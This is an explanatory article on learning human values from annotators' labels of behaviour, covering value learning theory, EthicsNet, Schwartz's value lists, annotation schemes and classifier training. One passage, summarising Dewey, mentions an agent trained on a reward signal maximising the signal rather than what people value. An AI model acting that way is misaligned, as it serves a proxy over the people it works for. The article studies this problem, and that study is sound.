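# Learning human values from annotations of human behaviour

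## What it means to learn values from labelled behaviour

Learning values from labelled behaviour is one of several ways to teach an AI system what people care about. Annotators look at records of human activity, such as video, text or computer logs, and label the values or goals they think the activity expresses. Developers then train a model on these labels so that it can label new activity in the same way, and a machine can act on the results. The approach is part of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend.

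An imaginary office worker, Dana, stays late four evenings out of five. One observer thinks she is ambitious. Another thinks she is afraid of losing her job. A third, who knows a little about her private life, or believes they do, suspects that she is avoiding home. All three have seen the same behaviour, but the difference between their explanations matters to anyone who wants to help her. An assistant program that got her work done by five would help if she is ambitious, because she could then take on more, but not if she is avoiding home.

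Dana is the *subject*, the person whose behaviour is observed and labelled. The *annotator* assigns the label, and may be an expert, a paid crowd worker, another AI model, or Dana herself. A label from Dana is a first-person label, and one from anyone else is a third-party label. A *value* is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as security or achievement. A *goal* is the particular outcome she is pursuing in the recorded activity, such as finishing a budget before Thursday. The label "ambition" is close to the value of achievement, and "fear of losing the job" is close to security. "Avoiding home" is harder to match to a value because it identifies what Dana wants to get away from but not what she cares about underneath. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each state or action a number for how good it is, which an agent tries to maximise. What a system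 has learned about Dana is often turned into a reward function so that a machine can act on it.

### The value learning problem

Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, thinks developers are unlikely to succeed by writing down what people want instead of learning it from behaviour, because even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results. Machine learning, however, is good at using data to pick out one hypothesis from a vast number. The value learning problem is how to build a system that infers what people want, given that nobody can write it down. Nick Bostrom discusses it at length in *Superintelligence*, and Nate Soares made it the title of a paper.

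An early proposal came from Daniel Dewey in *Learning What to Value* (2011), which LessWrong summarises in its reference entry on the subject. Dewey objected to training an agent on a reward signal alone, on the ground that the agent may end up maximising the signal while what people value goes elsewhere. His alternative gives the agent a pool of candidate utility functions (for present purposes, reward functions that can depend on the whole history of events) and a probability for each, which changes with what the agent observes. The agent scores an action by its average worth across the pool:

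expected value of an action = sum over all candidates U of (probability of U given the history so far) × (worth of the action according to U)

Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.5 to Dana being ambitious, 0.3 to her fearing for her job and 0.2 to her avoiding home. Getting her out of the office by five is worth 6 if she is ambitious, 4 if she is afraid and −10 if she is avoiding home, while leaving her alone is worth 0. The expected value of getting her out is then 3 + 1.2 − 2 = 2.2, so the assistant does it. If new evidence changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the expected value becomes 1.8 + 0.8 − 5 = −2.4, and the assistant should leave her alone. An annotator's label could be evidence of this kind. Dewey's scheme doesn't specify how much a piece of evidence should change the probabilities, and working that out is most of the difficulty with labels.

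Shah calls the project ambitious because it aims to do more than imitate people, which could at best match them. A perfect copy of Dana would stay late four evenings out of five, but a system that knew what she stayed for might find her a better way to get it. To isolate the question of definition, Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to put a person in any simulated environment, with fake memories of her life so far, and see what she does.

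One reader replied under Shah's post that using data only moves the problem. Somebody still has to specify what counts as the human in the data, how to handle a human who is inconsistent, and which of the many goals that fit the same actions is the right one. Each of these choices can go wrong, just as a handwritten list of values can. Shah largely agreed and went on to argue that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for. A formal impossibility result strengthens the point about multiple goals. The reader's objection is a good one against anyone who expects data to remove the need for human judgement about values, but it is weaker against a method that openly hires annotators to supply that judgement.

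### Three kinds of evidence

Behaviour alone is the most plentiful evidence, because people produce records of it anyway, without anyone having to question them. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system takes a record of what a person did and searches for a reward function under which those actions would make sense. Armstrong (2020), in *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?*, asked other researchers for data on more than a thousand real people making non-trivial decisions in circumstances that were not too complicated. The suggestions he collected included auction bids, votes, online dating, poker and recordings of people playing Minecraft. But inferring a reward function from behaviour requires an assumption about how the person chooses. Dana's four late evenings fit ambition, fear and avoidance equally well, and they also fit habit.

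Researchers have more control when they ask people to choose between options. In preference learning, a person sees two or more options and picks one, and the system infers a reward function from many such picks. A researcher could offer Dana a promotion with longer hours or her present post with a guaranteed contract. An ambitious Dana should take the promotion and a frightened one the contract, so this one question can distinguish between two explanations that months of door records would not. But the researcher has to think of the right question, and if nobody suspects trouble at home, nobody offers an option that would reveal it. What Dana picks on a screen may also differ from what she does at six in the evening.

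With third-party labels, someone other than Dana looks at the record and names the value or goal. *Towards an End-to-End Personal Fine-Tuning Framework for AI Value Alignment* (Watson, Viana and colleagues, 2024) defines behavioural annotation as labelling data with the behaviours it demonstrates, and allows labels for the values behind those behaviours too. Its example of an annotator's input is "The man in the red shirt is being rude at around 1:28". The method is attractive because annotators can use their experience of people to identify what a camera doesn't record, such as rudeness or a person's reasons for staying late at the office, though they may be wrong about this man or about Dana. A suggestion Armstrong received from Jan Brauner raises the further complication that any labelled dataset is itself a record of human behaviour, because a person had to choose each label. The label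 "ambition" is therefore evidence about the annotator as well as about Dana.

### Three meanings of "want"

The idea that a system should learn what people actually want has at least three meanings. In the *predictive* sense, a person's wants are the values that best predict her behaviour. If a model correctly forecasts Dana's week by assuming that she puts a high value on being at her desk after six, then she wants to be at her desk. In the *reported* sense, she wants what she says she wants, which may be to get home for dinner. In the *reflective* sense, she wants what she would endorse after thinking it over with the relevant facts. Perhaps promotions at her firm have nothing to do with hours, and she would stop staying late if she found out.

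An assistant would act differently depending on which of these senses it used. Using the predictive sense, it would book Dana's meetings for the evening. Using the reported sense, it would keep the evening free, and using the reflective sense, it would tell her how promotions work. In *Alignment*, Moore and Gottlieb quote a version of the question from the recent literature, about whether an assistant should follow instructions that would harm the user or that rest on factual mistakes. Alongside it they give the best-known statement of the reflective sense, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 phrase "our wish if we knew more, thought faster".

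People disagree about which sense of "values" is the right one. Lukas, a commenter on Shah's post, agreed that his behaviour across many situations would show that he cared about esteem, comfort and romance, but he did not want a machine to treat these as his values. He identified with the life goals he held on reflection, and said he would rewrite himself to pursue them better if he could. He thought that treating everything his behaviour implied as a value would be like treating his cognitive biases as values.

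Reflection may not lead to a single set of goals. Shah thought it broadly correct that the goals a person reaches on reflection depend on which convincing moral arguments they happen to hear. Lukas hoped that such accidents would rarely overturn what he cared about most, but he had no proof. LessWrong's entry adds that human values can change and that a powerful AI could change them.

Learning people's reflective wants from their reported ones is also risky. Another commenter suggested first learning how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, then learning the values. Shah pointed out that this assumes people can make mistakes in anything they do except saying how they want their lives to go. He thought this assumption was better than most but could still be false.

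Third-party annotators may label values in any of the three senses, depending on what they think the question is. If they answer "Why is she still there?", they guess at the cause of the behaviour, which is closest to the predictive sense. If they answer "What would she tell you?", they give a second-hand report. If they answer "What does she really need?", they judge what she would value on reflection, or apply their own idea of a good life. The label "ambition" could be an answer to any of these questions.

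### EthicsNet and the case against a fixed dataset

In 2018 a small non-profit called EthicsNet set out to collect examples of good behaviour on a large scale. Its co-founder, the engineer Nell Watson, explained why in Irish Tech News' *Nell Watson on Artificial and Ethical Intelligence*. She said that many of the algorithms behind recent advances dated from the 1980s and had become useful only once there was good data to train them. She added that no such data existed for prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that is considerate of others. People can often recognise this behaviour but find it hard to put into words. This difficulty is the value learning problem, which EthicsNet proposed to address with examples.

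EthicsNet's contest page, *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, offered up to $10,000 for ideas on how to build the dataset. The dataset was to follow the example of ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that had given machine vision researchers training material and a common benchmark. EthicsNet wanted to gather "basic ethical intuitions" quickly and simply, and hoped only for a machine that behaved about as well as a well-raised young child or a friendly dog. The judges gave the most weight, 30 points in 100, to whether a scheme could work on a small non-profit's budget. In September 2018 they named five winners, who shared the money in descending amounts.

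First place went to G Gordon Worley III for *A developmentally-situated approach to teaching normative behavior to AI*. Worley argues against building a traditional dataset, concluding that it "will come up short". Worley starts from how people learn norms. Children act, other people respond, and the children adjust. They learn how to handle particular cases long before they can state a principle. What they can understand also depends on their stage of development, so a parent tells a small child never to hit anyone and leaves self-defence for later. Worley sees no reason to expect AI systems to learn norms in a wholly different way.

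Worley instead proposed collecting feedback through products that people already use for other purposes. A personal assistant program would watch how its user behaves and take actions, and the user would tell it which actions were welcome. He acknowledged that learning would go only as fast as people respond, that EthicsNet would need large AI companies as partners, and that users from different cultures would give the system conflicting corrections. The proposal also assumes that the AI system already has a drive to discover norms, and Worley leaves building that drive to others.

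Worley's premise that machines learn norms much as children do now looks weak in its strict form, because language models have picked up a great deal about everyday norms from fixed collections of text. But developers then correct those models with human feedback, which is closer to Worley's scheme than to EthicsNet's. His objection also applies to labelled behaviour for a reason that does not depend on child psychology. An annotator who writes "ambition" beside a record of Dana's week never hears back from Dana. An assistant that nudges her to leave at five and gets a sharp answer at least learns that something was wrong. However, it learns only which of its own actions she will tolerate, and still does not know why she stays.

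The project continued but moved away from labelled examples. In GOTO's *Machine Ethics, Artificial Intelligence & Humanity with Nell Watson & Priyanka Vergadia* (2021), an interview recorded before the pandemic, Watson said she was still trying to create the dataset. *Personal Fine-Tuning Implementations for AI Value Alignment*, by Nguyen, Pan and Watson, describes the versions that followed. EthicsNet Mark 1 was a questionnaire, which users found laborious; one of them called its question on political ideology too reductive. Mark 2 was a chat program that asked about a user's values and wrote up the answers as a short biography. About a fifth of users reported losing interest after a few questions. Mark 3, from March 2024, shows two statements and asks which one the user agrees with more. The team moved to choices between options to save users effort, and Nguyen and colleagues do not give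 Worley's argument as a reason.

Watson's later work moves further from the original plan. In *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025), users pick ready-made sets of written rules, such as a vegan or a Halachic set, and choose how strictly an AI agent must follow each on a scale from 1 to 5. A separate program checks the agent's plans against the rules before the agent acts. This approach returns to writing values down, but each user chooses which written rules apply.

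Other researchers built large collections of moral examples. *SCRUPLES*, by Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, contains 625,000 ethical judgements on 32,000 real-life anecdotes, so collecting judgements at scale was possible. But these judgements are about whether somebody behaved badly, not what that person wanted. Dana's colleagues might all agree that there is nothing wrong with staying late and still disagree about why she does it.

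### From value to action

Between what Dana cares about and what a machine does for her lie several steps:

value → behaviour → annotator's reading → label → model → action

Suppose Dana works late because she fears for her job. A heavy month and a convenient late train also keep her at her desk, and the record does not separate these causes. An annotator sees the long hours and steady work and interprets them as drive. The form offers a fixed list of values, so the annotator ticks "achievement", and any doubt the annotator had goes unrecorded. Developers train a model on thousands of these labels, and it learns to predict which labels annotators will give to which records. Testing the model against more labels measures its agreement with annotators, which may be excellent even if every annotator is wrong about Dana. An assistant then uses the model to interpret her latest week, infers that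 she values achievement, and puts her name forward for a demanding new project. She is too frightened to turn it down. She now stays late every weekday evening, which makes the next annotator even more likely to mistake her fear for ambition.

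## What annotators are asked to label

Before the annotator ticked "achievement" for Dana, the form's designer had already decided what to record of Dana's life, how much of it to show at once, which answers to offer, how to grade them and whom to ask. Each of these decisions affects what the label means.

### The record, the unit and the scale

Many projects label text. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) contains 9,324 arguments from sources including newspaper editorials, an EU consultation website and a book of Islamic sermons. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses the private chat histories of 18 people. *Behavior2Value* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses shopping logs from Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. Other researchers use video or recordings of what people do on a screen.

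The unit is the stretch of record that receives one label. A single click in an online shop reveals little, so Hou and colleagues label a whole purchase together with what the shopper did in the same product category during the day before, an average of 341 actions. Koo and colleagues split a chat wherever two hours pass without a message. In their trials, cutoffs of under an hour often split a conversation mid-topic, and cutoffs of over four hours joined unrelated conversations. The choice of unit would matter for Dana too, because an annotator who sees one late evening will probably attribute it to a deadline, while one who sees a month of them will attribute them to her character.

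The simplest scale is yes or no. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), the crowd workers who labelled arguments for ValueEval identified relevant values with a yes/no question. They had to pick one to five values per argument, so they couldn't label an argument as expressing no values. Hou and colleagues allow the label "none" when there is too little evidence. Koo and colleagues use a scale from 1 (the writer shows the opposite of the value) to 5 (the writer strongly shows the value), plus a separate code for "no data". Without that code, values that nobody had discussed got misleadingly low ratings.

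Annotation schemes differ in how they treat opposition to a value. Annotators who follow the guidelines in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) ignore whether a sentence supports or rejects a value, so they would label "I never went to church" as expressing tradition. On Koo and colleagues' scale, the same sentence would presumably score 1 or 2 for tradition. On the scale in *Labels have Human Values* (2026), 1 means the text contradicts the value, but 2 means the value is absent. A developer who pooled these labels without reading the instructions would train a model to treat the same sentence both as strong evidence of tradition and as evidence against it.

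Koo and colleagues used an AI model, Gemma 3, as their annotator and ran it on servers their university controlled because the messages were private. Hou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 summarise each shopping log and propose labels, which people then corrected. Any detail the model leaves out of the summary cannot affect the label it proposes. Three psychology experts also labelled 1,000 purchases from scratch as a reference.

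### Fixed lists of values

Value researchers in AI most often use a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he derives ten basic values from people's biological needs, what they need to deal with one another, and what groups need to survive. When researchers in 18 countries added values they thought his survey had missed, the additions fitted into the existing ten. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same range of values into 19 and tested the division on 6,059 people in ten countries.

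| Value | What it aims at | Values in the list of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Personal; societal |
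| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to one | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, roughly in the order of the table, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbours on the circle have similar motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Seeking success for oneself is compatible with seeking authority over others, so achievement lies next to power. Seeking success often gets in the way of helping people, so benevolence lies opposite achievement. Schwartz reports support for this structure from samples in 67 nations.

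The circle also explains why neighbouring values are hard to tell apart. Schwartz and colleagues compare the values to the continuous circle of colours, where someone has to decide at what point red becomes orange, and Schwartz himself called his original division "arbitrary". If Dana stays late at work, the door records are the same whatever her reason, but the value depends on the reason. It is achievement if she wants others to see her succeed, power if she is after her manager's job, face if she would be ashamed to miss the deadline, conformity if her manager expects her to stay, and dependability if her team would otherwise have to finish without her.

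A longer list makes each value narrower but also gives annotators more similar values to choose between. On the list of ten, Dana's fear of losing her job fits "security", which includes the stability of one's own life. On the list of 19, "personal security" means safety in one's immediate environment, and an annotator could just as well choose "face", or "resources" because she would lose her salary.

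Language models have the same difficulty. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) asked twenty models to name the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. In 50.9% of the errors, the model chose a value neighbouring the correct one. If each model's wrong answers had been random, allowing for its overuse of certain labels, the share would have been 24.4%. Some confusions ran mostly in one direction. The models labelled 16.5% of the conformity texts as security but only 1.9% of the security texts as conformity. A model may therefore conclude that Dana stays because she is afraid, when she stays because her manager expects it.

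Nineteen questions per item are also a lot for a person to answer. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people label 5,211 social media posts using a tree of values. Annotators first considered broad groups of values, such as those about outcomes for oneself, and opened only the groups they thought the post expressed. They rated values from 0 to 6. The tree saves time, but an annotator who skips a broad group never considers the values inside it.

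### Motives in free text

An annotator who answers in free text can write "to avoid going home", which no item on Schwartz's list captures. Two projects in commonsense reasoning collected many such answers before today's language models. For *Event2Mind*, Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018) took nearly 25,000 short descriptions of events, such as "PersonX drinks a cup of coffee", and showed each to three crowd workers. The workers said whether PersonX had caused the event willingly. If so, they completed the sentence "PersonX wants…" with up to three reasons, such as "to wake up". They also described how PersonX and others would feel afterwards.

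In *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to 877,108 if-then statements of nine types. For "PersonX stays late at the office", workers might have written that PersonX intended to finish a report, needed to cancel dinner first, will want to sleep afterwards and seems hard-working. Sap and colleagues preferred free text because annotators take a long time to learn a large set of categories, which would probably leave out much of what people know.

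PersonX is not a specific person, and Rashkin and colleagues say they are modelling stereotypical intents. Several answers to one question can all be correct, because each describes a reason that people often have. "To impress the boss", "to keep the job" and "to avoid going home" could all be correct labels for the sentence about staying late. They would accurately describe office workers in general, but they wouldn't show which reason is Dana's.

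Free-text labels have since returned, with a language model as the annotator. *Values in the Wild* (2025) instructs a model to read a person's conversation with a chatbot and name the values the person expresses, in one to four words each. The model must count only what the person explicitly states, and write "none" if there is nothing. Asking for technical help doesn't count, even on a subject where values matter. Counting only explicit statements prevents much guessing, but Dana's week might get no labels, since people seldom say why they are still at work.

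### Goals, feelings and verdicts

A goal is easier to check than a value. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of people carrying out tasks on websites and Android phones, each consisting of screenshots and the actions taken on them. A human or machine annotator described the task in a sentence. The researchers could check the description because each person had received the task before the recording began. A description matched if completing the task it described would also complete the original task, and vice versa.

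A recording of someone using a website or an Android device may fit several goals. Someone who books a table at a sushi restaurant may have wanted that restaurant, any sushi, or any restaurant nearby. When the task was to turn on the Wi-Fi and it was already on, annotators inferred that the person wanted to see the Wi-Fi settings. Two human annotators fully identified the task in about 80% of the web recordings and 76% of the Android ones. But the people recorded were doing tasks set by researchers, so the recordings don't contain anyone's own reasons for wanting a table.

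Some annotators are asked to label their own feelings about a recording rather than those of the person in it. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) published two such video datasets in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*. For Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE), about 13 people watched each of 61,046 silent clips, which averaged 14 seconds. From a list of 27 emotions, they chose the ones the clip evoked most strongly and rated each from 1 to 10. For Video to Valence (V2V), which contains 26,670 clips, annotators ranked clips by how pleasant they were to watch. Mazeika and colleagues regard emotions as strong indicators of what people value, but the labels concern the viewer's emotions, so a clip of somebody falling over can score high on amusement whatever the person who fell feels. The researchers also warn against treating the labels as accurate for individuals or across cultures.

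Annotators can instead judge whether conduct was right, as they did for the anecdotes in SCRUPLES. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe another such dataset, ETHICS, in which a sentence about pushing an elderly man in a wheelchair to the ground is labelled "Unacceptable". They object that the scenarios are generally simple and have clear answers, unlike many of the questions people ask a language model.

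### Dana's week in five vocabularies

Suppose five annotators receive the same record of Dana's week, with door times, screen activity and a silent clip of her at her desk at 8 p.m. The annotator given Schwartz's list of values chooses "achievement". The one given a blank text box writes "to avoid going home". The one asked for a task goal writes "finish the budget before Thursday". The one asked about feelings reports empathic pain of 4 out of 10, and the one asked to judge Dana's conduct answers "acceptable".

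All five labels could be correct, but none can be converted into another. Dana could be trying to finish the budget out of ambition or fear, so her goal doesn't show what she values. Knowing that she is ambitious isn't enough to identify her goal either, because she might be spending the evening on an application to another firm. If she had promised to collect a child at six, the verdict on her conduct might change while her goal and values stayed the same. The viewer's empathic pain may come more from the viewer's own years in an office than from anything about Dana. A developer who wanted to turn goal labels into value labels would already need to know why Dana cares about the budget.

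### Expressed, held or approved

A single label can have several meanings. If an annotator labels a record of Dana's behaviour "achievement", this may mean that the record expresses achievement, so that it conveys striving for success to whoever looks at it. It may mean that Dana holds the value, so that success is important to her. Or the annotator may think that working hard is good and be giving her credit for it. Suppose Dana messages her manager at nine in the evening about how committed she is, because she is terrified of the next round of redundancies. The message expresses achievement, but Dana may care little about success, and a colleague might disapprove of her sending it.

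| Source of the labels | What a label reports |
|---|---|
| Mirzakhmedova and colleagues | A value expressed by an argument |
| Epstein and colleagues | How far a post expresses a value, in the annotator's eyes |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | The main value a text expresses, whether or not the conduct is acceptable |
| Koo and colleagues | Values a person expresses within one relationship |
| Hou and colleagues | Values that a buyer shows in one purchase, taken as a sign of values held |
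| Rashkin and colleagues; Sap and colleagues | Motives that a typical person would have |
| Berkovitch and colleagues | The task that a person had received |
| Mazeika and colleagues | The viewer's own feelings |
| ETHICS | Approval or disapproval of conduct |

Most of the value labels in the table describe the values a person expresses, and the researchers generally say so. Koo and colleagues speak of "demonstrated" values and do not treat a person's manner with a colleague as more authentic than their manner with their mother. Hou and colleagues label what one purchase shows, but they go further by describing values as the stable drivers behind what people buy. They acknowledge that someone who makes an expensive purchase may still care about price. To act for Dana, an assistant must infer the values Dana holds from the values Dana expresses, and an annotator asked only about expression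 has given no opinion on that inference.

### Are value words too vague?

Klingefjord and colleagues have a more basic complaint about value lists. They argue that words such as "freedom" and "authenticity" are too uninformative to guide a model, since two people can endorse the same word and mean different things by it. The talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* gives the example of a written principle for Claude, Anthropic's language model. The principle called for responses that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", but it didn't specify what this requires in a given conversation.

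One proposal describes values by what a person pays attention to when choosing. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines values as criteria used in choice that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects something the person cherishes. A language model interviews people about choices they have made, asks what they attended to, discards the merely instrumental items and puts the rest on a "values card". Honesty then becomes several values, because one person attends to the strength of the evidence for a claim, another to how the listener might misunderstand it, and a third to whether the words feel true as they speak them.

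In Dana's case, the time of the last train would be excluded because it matters only as a means to something else. If she is ambitious, she might attend to whether her budget will stand out from the others, and if she is frightened, to whether anyone could blame her for a mistake. An assistant would learn much more from these descriptions than from "achievement" or "security". In a trial with 500 Americans, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, but this measures their satisfaction, not whether they attend to those things when they choose.

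The objection is convincing when the goal is to guide action. But Schwartz's broad words are useful for comparing the priorities of many people, and some loss of detail is acceptable for that. Most third-party annotators also can't use the proposed remedy, because door records don't show what Dana attends to. Hou and colleagues offer a partial substitute. For each value on their list, they specify which behaviours count as evidence for it, which count against it, and how it differs from similar values. This makes labels more specific without an interview, but the annotator still has to infer what the behaviour meant to the shopper.

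### Asking people about their own answers

First-person labels avoid some of that inference. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, October 2026) presents Re3Culture, a dataset built with more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each participant chose a question about a realistic situation, such as one about duties to parents. They selected the values that mattered to their judgement from a list prepared for that question, added any that were missing and ranked them. They then wrote an answer guided by the ranking and noted which responses would be inappropriate.

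Participants did this from their own point of view and from the one they believed their community expected. Separating the two would help in Dana's case, since she might put dinner at home first but report that everyone around her expects long hours. If an outside annotator wrote "conformity", it would be unclear whether Dana shared the expectation or merely gave in to it.

Yao and colleagues also gave participants a standard Schwartz questionnaire and tested whether it predicted which of two values the same person would rank higher in a particular situation. Its predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be partly because priorities changed with the topic. Conformity carried more weight than self-direction in questions of law and rights, and much less in questions about personal life choices. A language model had also translated the participants'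 chosen values into Schwartz's ten, and any errors it made could have lowered the accuracy.

Answers alone would have hidden some of these differences. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first was concerned with accuracy and the second with public safety and social order. People's choices between chatbot responses were no clearer a guide to their values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people had given for such choices in an earlier dataset and found that 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

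A language model judged that the written answers fitted the participants' ranked values in 95.3% of cases. This is weaker support than it seems, because participants were told to base their answers on the ranking, and the figure was still 84.5% after the researchers swapped the top two values. The participants were also labelling answers they had written for the study, not things they had done. Dana might sincerely rank her family first when asked about overtime on a Sunday, but still work late on Monday.

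## Training a model to predict the labels

Annotators cannot review every week of every office worker's life, so developers train a model on the few thousand records the annotators have labeled and use it to label the rest.

### The training objective

Most of these models take text as input. A common choice is an encoder, a fairly small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. Developers add a final layer that converts those numbers into one score per value, and a sigmoid function turns each score into a probability. Schwartz's longer list of values gives 19 probabilities, which need not add up to 1 because a text may express several values or none.

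The annotator's answer is a list of 19 ones and zeros. If y is the annotator's label for a value and p is the model's probability for it, training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/19) × sum over the 19 values of [y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Suppose the form has only three values, and an annotator has marked Dana's record 1 for achievement, 0 for security and 0 for conformity. The model's probabilities are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The three terms are −log 0.8 = 0.22, −log 0.6 = 0.51 and −log 0.9 = 0.11, so the loss, which is their mean, is 0.28. Security contributes most of the loss, so training will lower the probability the model gives security on records like this one. If Dana is afraid of losing her job, the annotator's 0 for security is wrong, and training will move the model's probability further from the correct label.

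When several annotators label the same record, the developer has to decide what y should be. Say two of three annotators tick achievement and the third ticks security. A majority vote gives hard labels of 1 for achievement and 0 for security, while keeping the shares gives soft labels of 0.67 and 0.33. The formula works with either. For a share q, the loss is lowest where its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero, which is at p = q. A model trained on the shares therefore learns to output about 0.33 for security. That number estimates the share of annotators who would tick security, which is different from the probability that Dana cares about it.

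Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, used a cruder form of soft label for posts on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. GPT-4 labelled each post five times. A value found in four or five runs counted as 1, in three runs as 0.6, and in fewer as 0. They also tried plain averages, but the trained model's predictions then bunched in the middle of the scale. The labels reflect agreement between runs of one model instead of between different people, though GPT-4's runs agreed more on posts where human experts agreed.

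### Rare values and the F-score

Some values are rare. In a collection of 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos, societal security occurs in 8 to 9% of sentences and humility in fewer than 3%. A model that never predicted humility would be right about it more than 97% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure.

Researchers mostly report the F-score instead. It combines precision, the share of the model's positive labels that match the annotators', with recall, the share of the annotators' positive labels that the model found:

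F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a hypothetical set of 100 records of office workers, annotators have marked 10 "security". The model marks 8, and 6 of those match the annotators' labels. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, its recall is 6/10 = 0.60 and its F-score is 0.67. Its accuracy is 94%, but a model that never marked "security" would reach 90%, with an F-score of 0. With many values, the macro F-score averages the values equally, while the weighted F-score gives more weight to frequent values.

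The F-score also depends on the cut-off at which a probability becomes a "yes". The usual cut-off is 0.5, which the predicted probabilities for rare values seldom reach. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, raised an encoder's macro F-score from 0.282 to 0.315 just by choosing a better cut-off. Adding neighbouring sentences, specialised word lists or topic information added at most another 0.005. Small improvements reported for new methods may therefore have little to do with recognising values. Yeste and Rosso's *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.18, which suits the F-score but assigns a value to a sentence even when its predicted probability is only 18%.

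### ValueEval and Touché

Two competitions shaped this line of research. In ValueEval 2023, part of the SemEval series of language-processing contests, participants had to identify the values behind arguments in the dataset by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues. In ValueEval 2024, held at the CLEF conference's argumentation lab, Touché, they had to identify the values in single sentences from the news articles and manifestos, in nine languages, and also predict whether a sentence presented each value as attained or constrained.

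The best English entry in 2024 had a macro F-score of about 0.28. Yeste and Rosso have since reached 0.332 by combining several encoders, with most of the gain coming from the cut-off. The data may be part of the difficulty, since only about 14% of the English sentences were originally written in English and the rest were machine-translated. Detecting whether a sentence expresses any value at all is much easier, and their encoder had an F-score of about 0.73 on that task. Using this as a first filter did not improve the 19-value results, because the second step could not recover sentences the filter had wrongly removed.

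Systems also transfer poorly between kinds of text. *The Value of Nothing* (Starovolsky-Shitrit, Neduva and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 competition as evidence that a method developed in one setting may fail in another. Milkova and Rudnev find that models trained on arguments often cannot separate text that expresses values from text that doesn't. A likely cause is that the 2023 label scheme had no "none" option, so a model trained on it had little chance to learn to recognise text that expresses no value. About half of the 2024 sentences are of this kind, and probably many of the sentences in Dana's emails are too.

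### Giving a model the guidelines

A developer can also skip training and put the annotation guidelines into a prompt for a general-purpose language model. The prompt lists the values with their definitions, sometimes adds a few labelled examples, and ends with the text to label. The developer then needs human labels only to check the results.

Yeste and Rosso compared the two approaches on the same news and manifesto sentences. Their best trained encoder, with 184 million parameters, had a macro F-score of 0.314. The best prompted model scored 0.241, although the largest had 123 billion parameters. The encoder had the advantage of training on 44,758 labelled sentences from the same collection, so it could learn the annotators' habits as well as the meaning of the values. The prompted models received definitions but no examples. They also date from 2024 and 2025, so prompting can now achieve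 at least these scores.

Supplying the whole document raised the encoders' scores but lowered those of the prompted models. Short passages explaining the values and how neighbouring ones differ raised every model's score by 0.013 to 0.030. In one document, a minister argued that sustaining living standards required immigration. From that sentence alone, the encoder predicted caring, a form of benevolence. With the full document and two passages about societal security, it predicted societal security, as the annotators had. In the same document, a commissioner conceded that irregular arrivals must be handled better. The annotators had labelled this as conformity to rules, but the two passages made the encoder wrongly add societal security.

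When Yeste and Rosso replaced the passages with randomly chosen ones, the encoder they tested kept most of its improvement, but the prompted model lost most of its improvement. The encoder seems to benefit from having any definitions in its training data, whereas a prompted model needs the definition relevant to the sentence it is labelling.

### From TikTok clips to value labels

Starovolsky-Shitrit and colleagues applied the whole process to video. To find influencers, they surveyed children and adolescents about whom they followed on TikTok, asked three chatbots for more names, and had two research assistants check the list. They collected 885 clips from 91 influencers. Annotators marked each of Schwartz's 19 values in each clip as endorsed (1), absent (0) or confronted (−1), meaning the clip contradicts or hinders it. Two annotators worked independently, and a third resolved their differences.

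In one clip, an influencer who has never played tennis tries to return a professional's serves and repeatedly misses. The annotators marked achievement as endorsed because he keeps trying, and face as confronted because he lets viewers watch him being humiliated.

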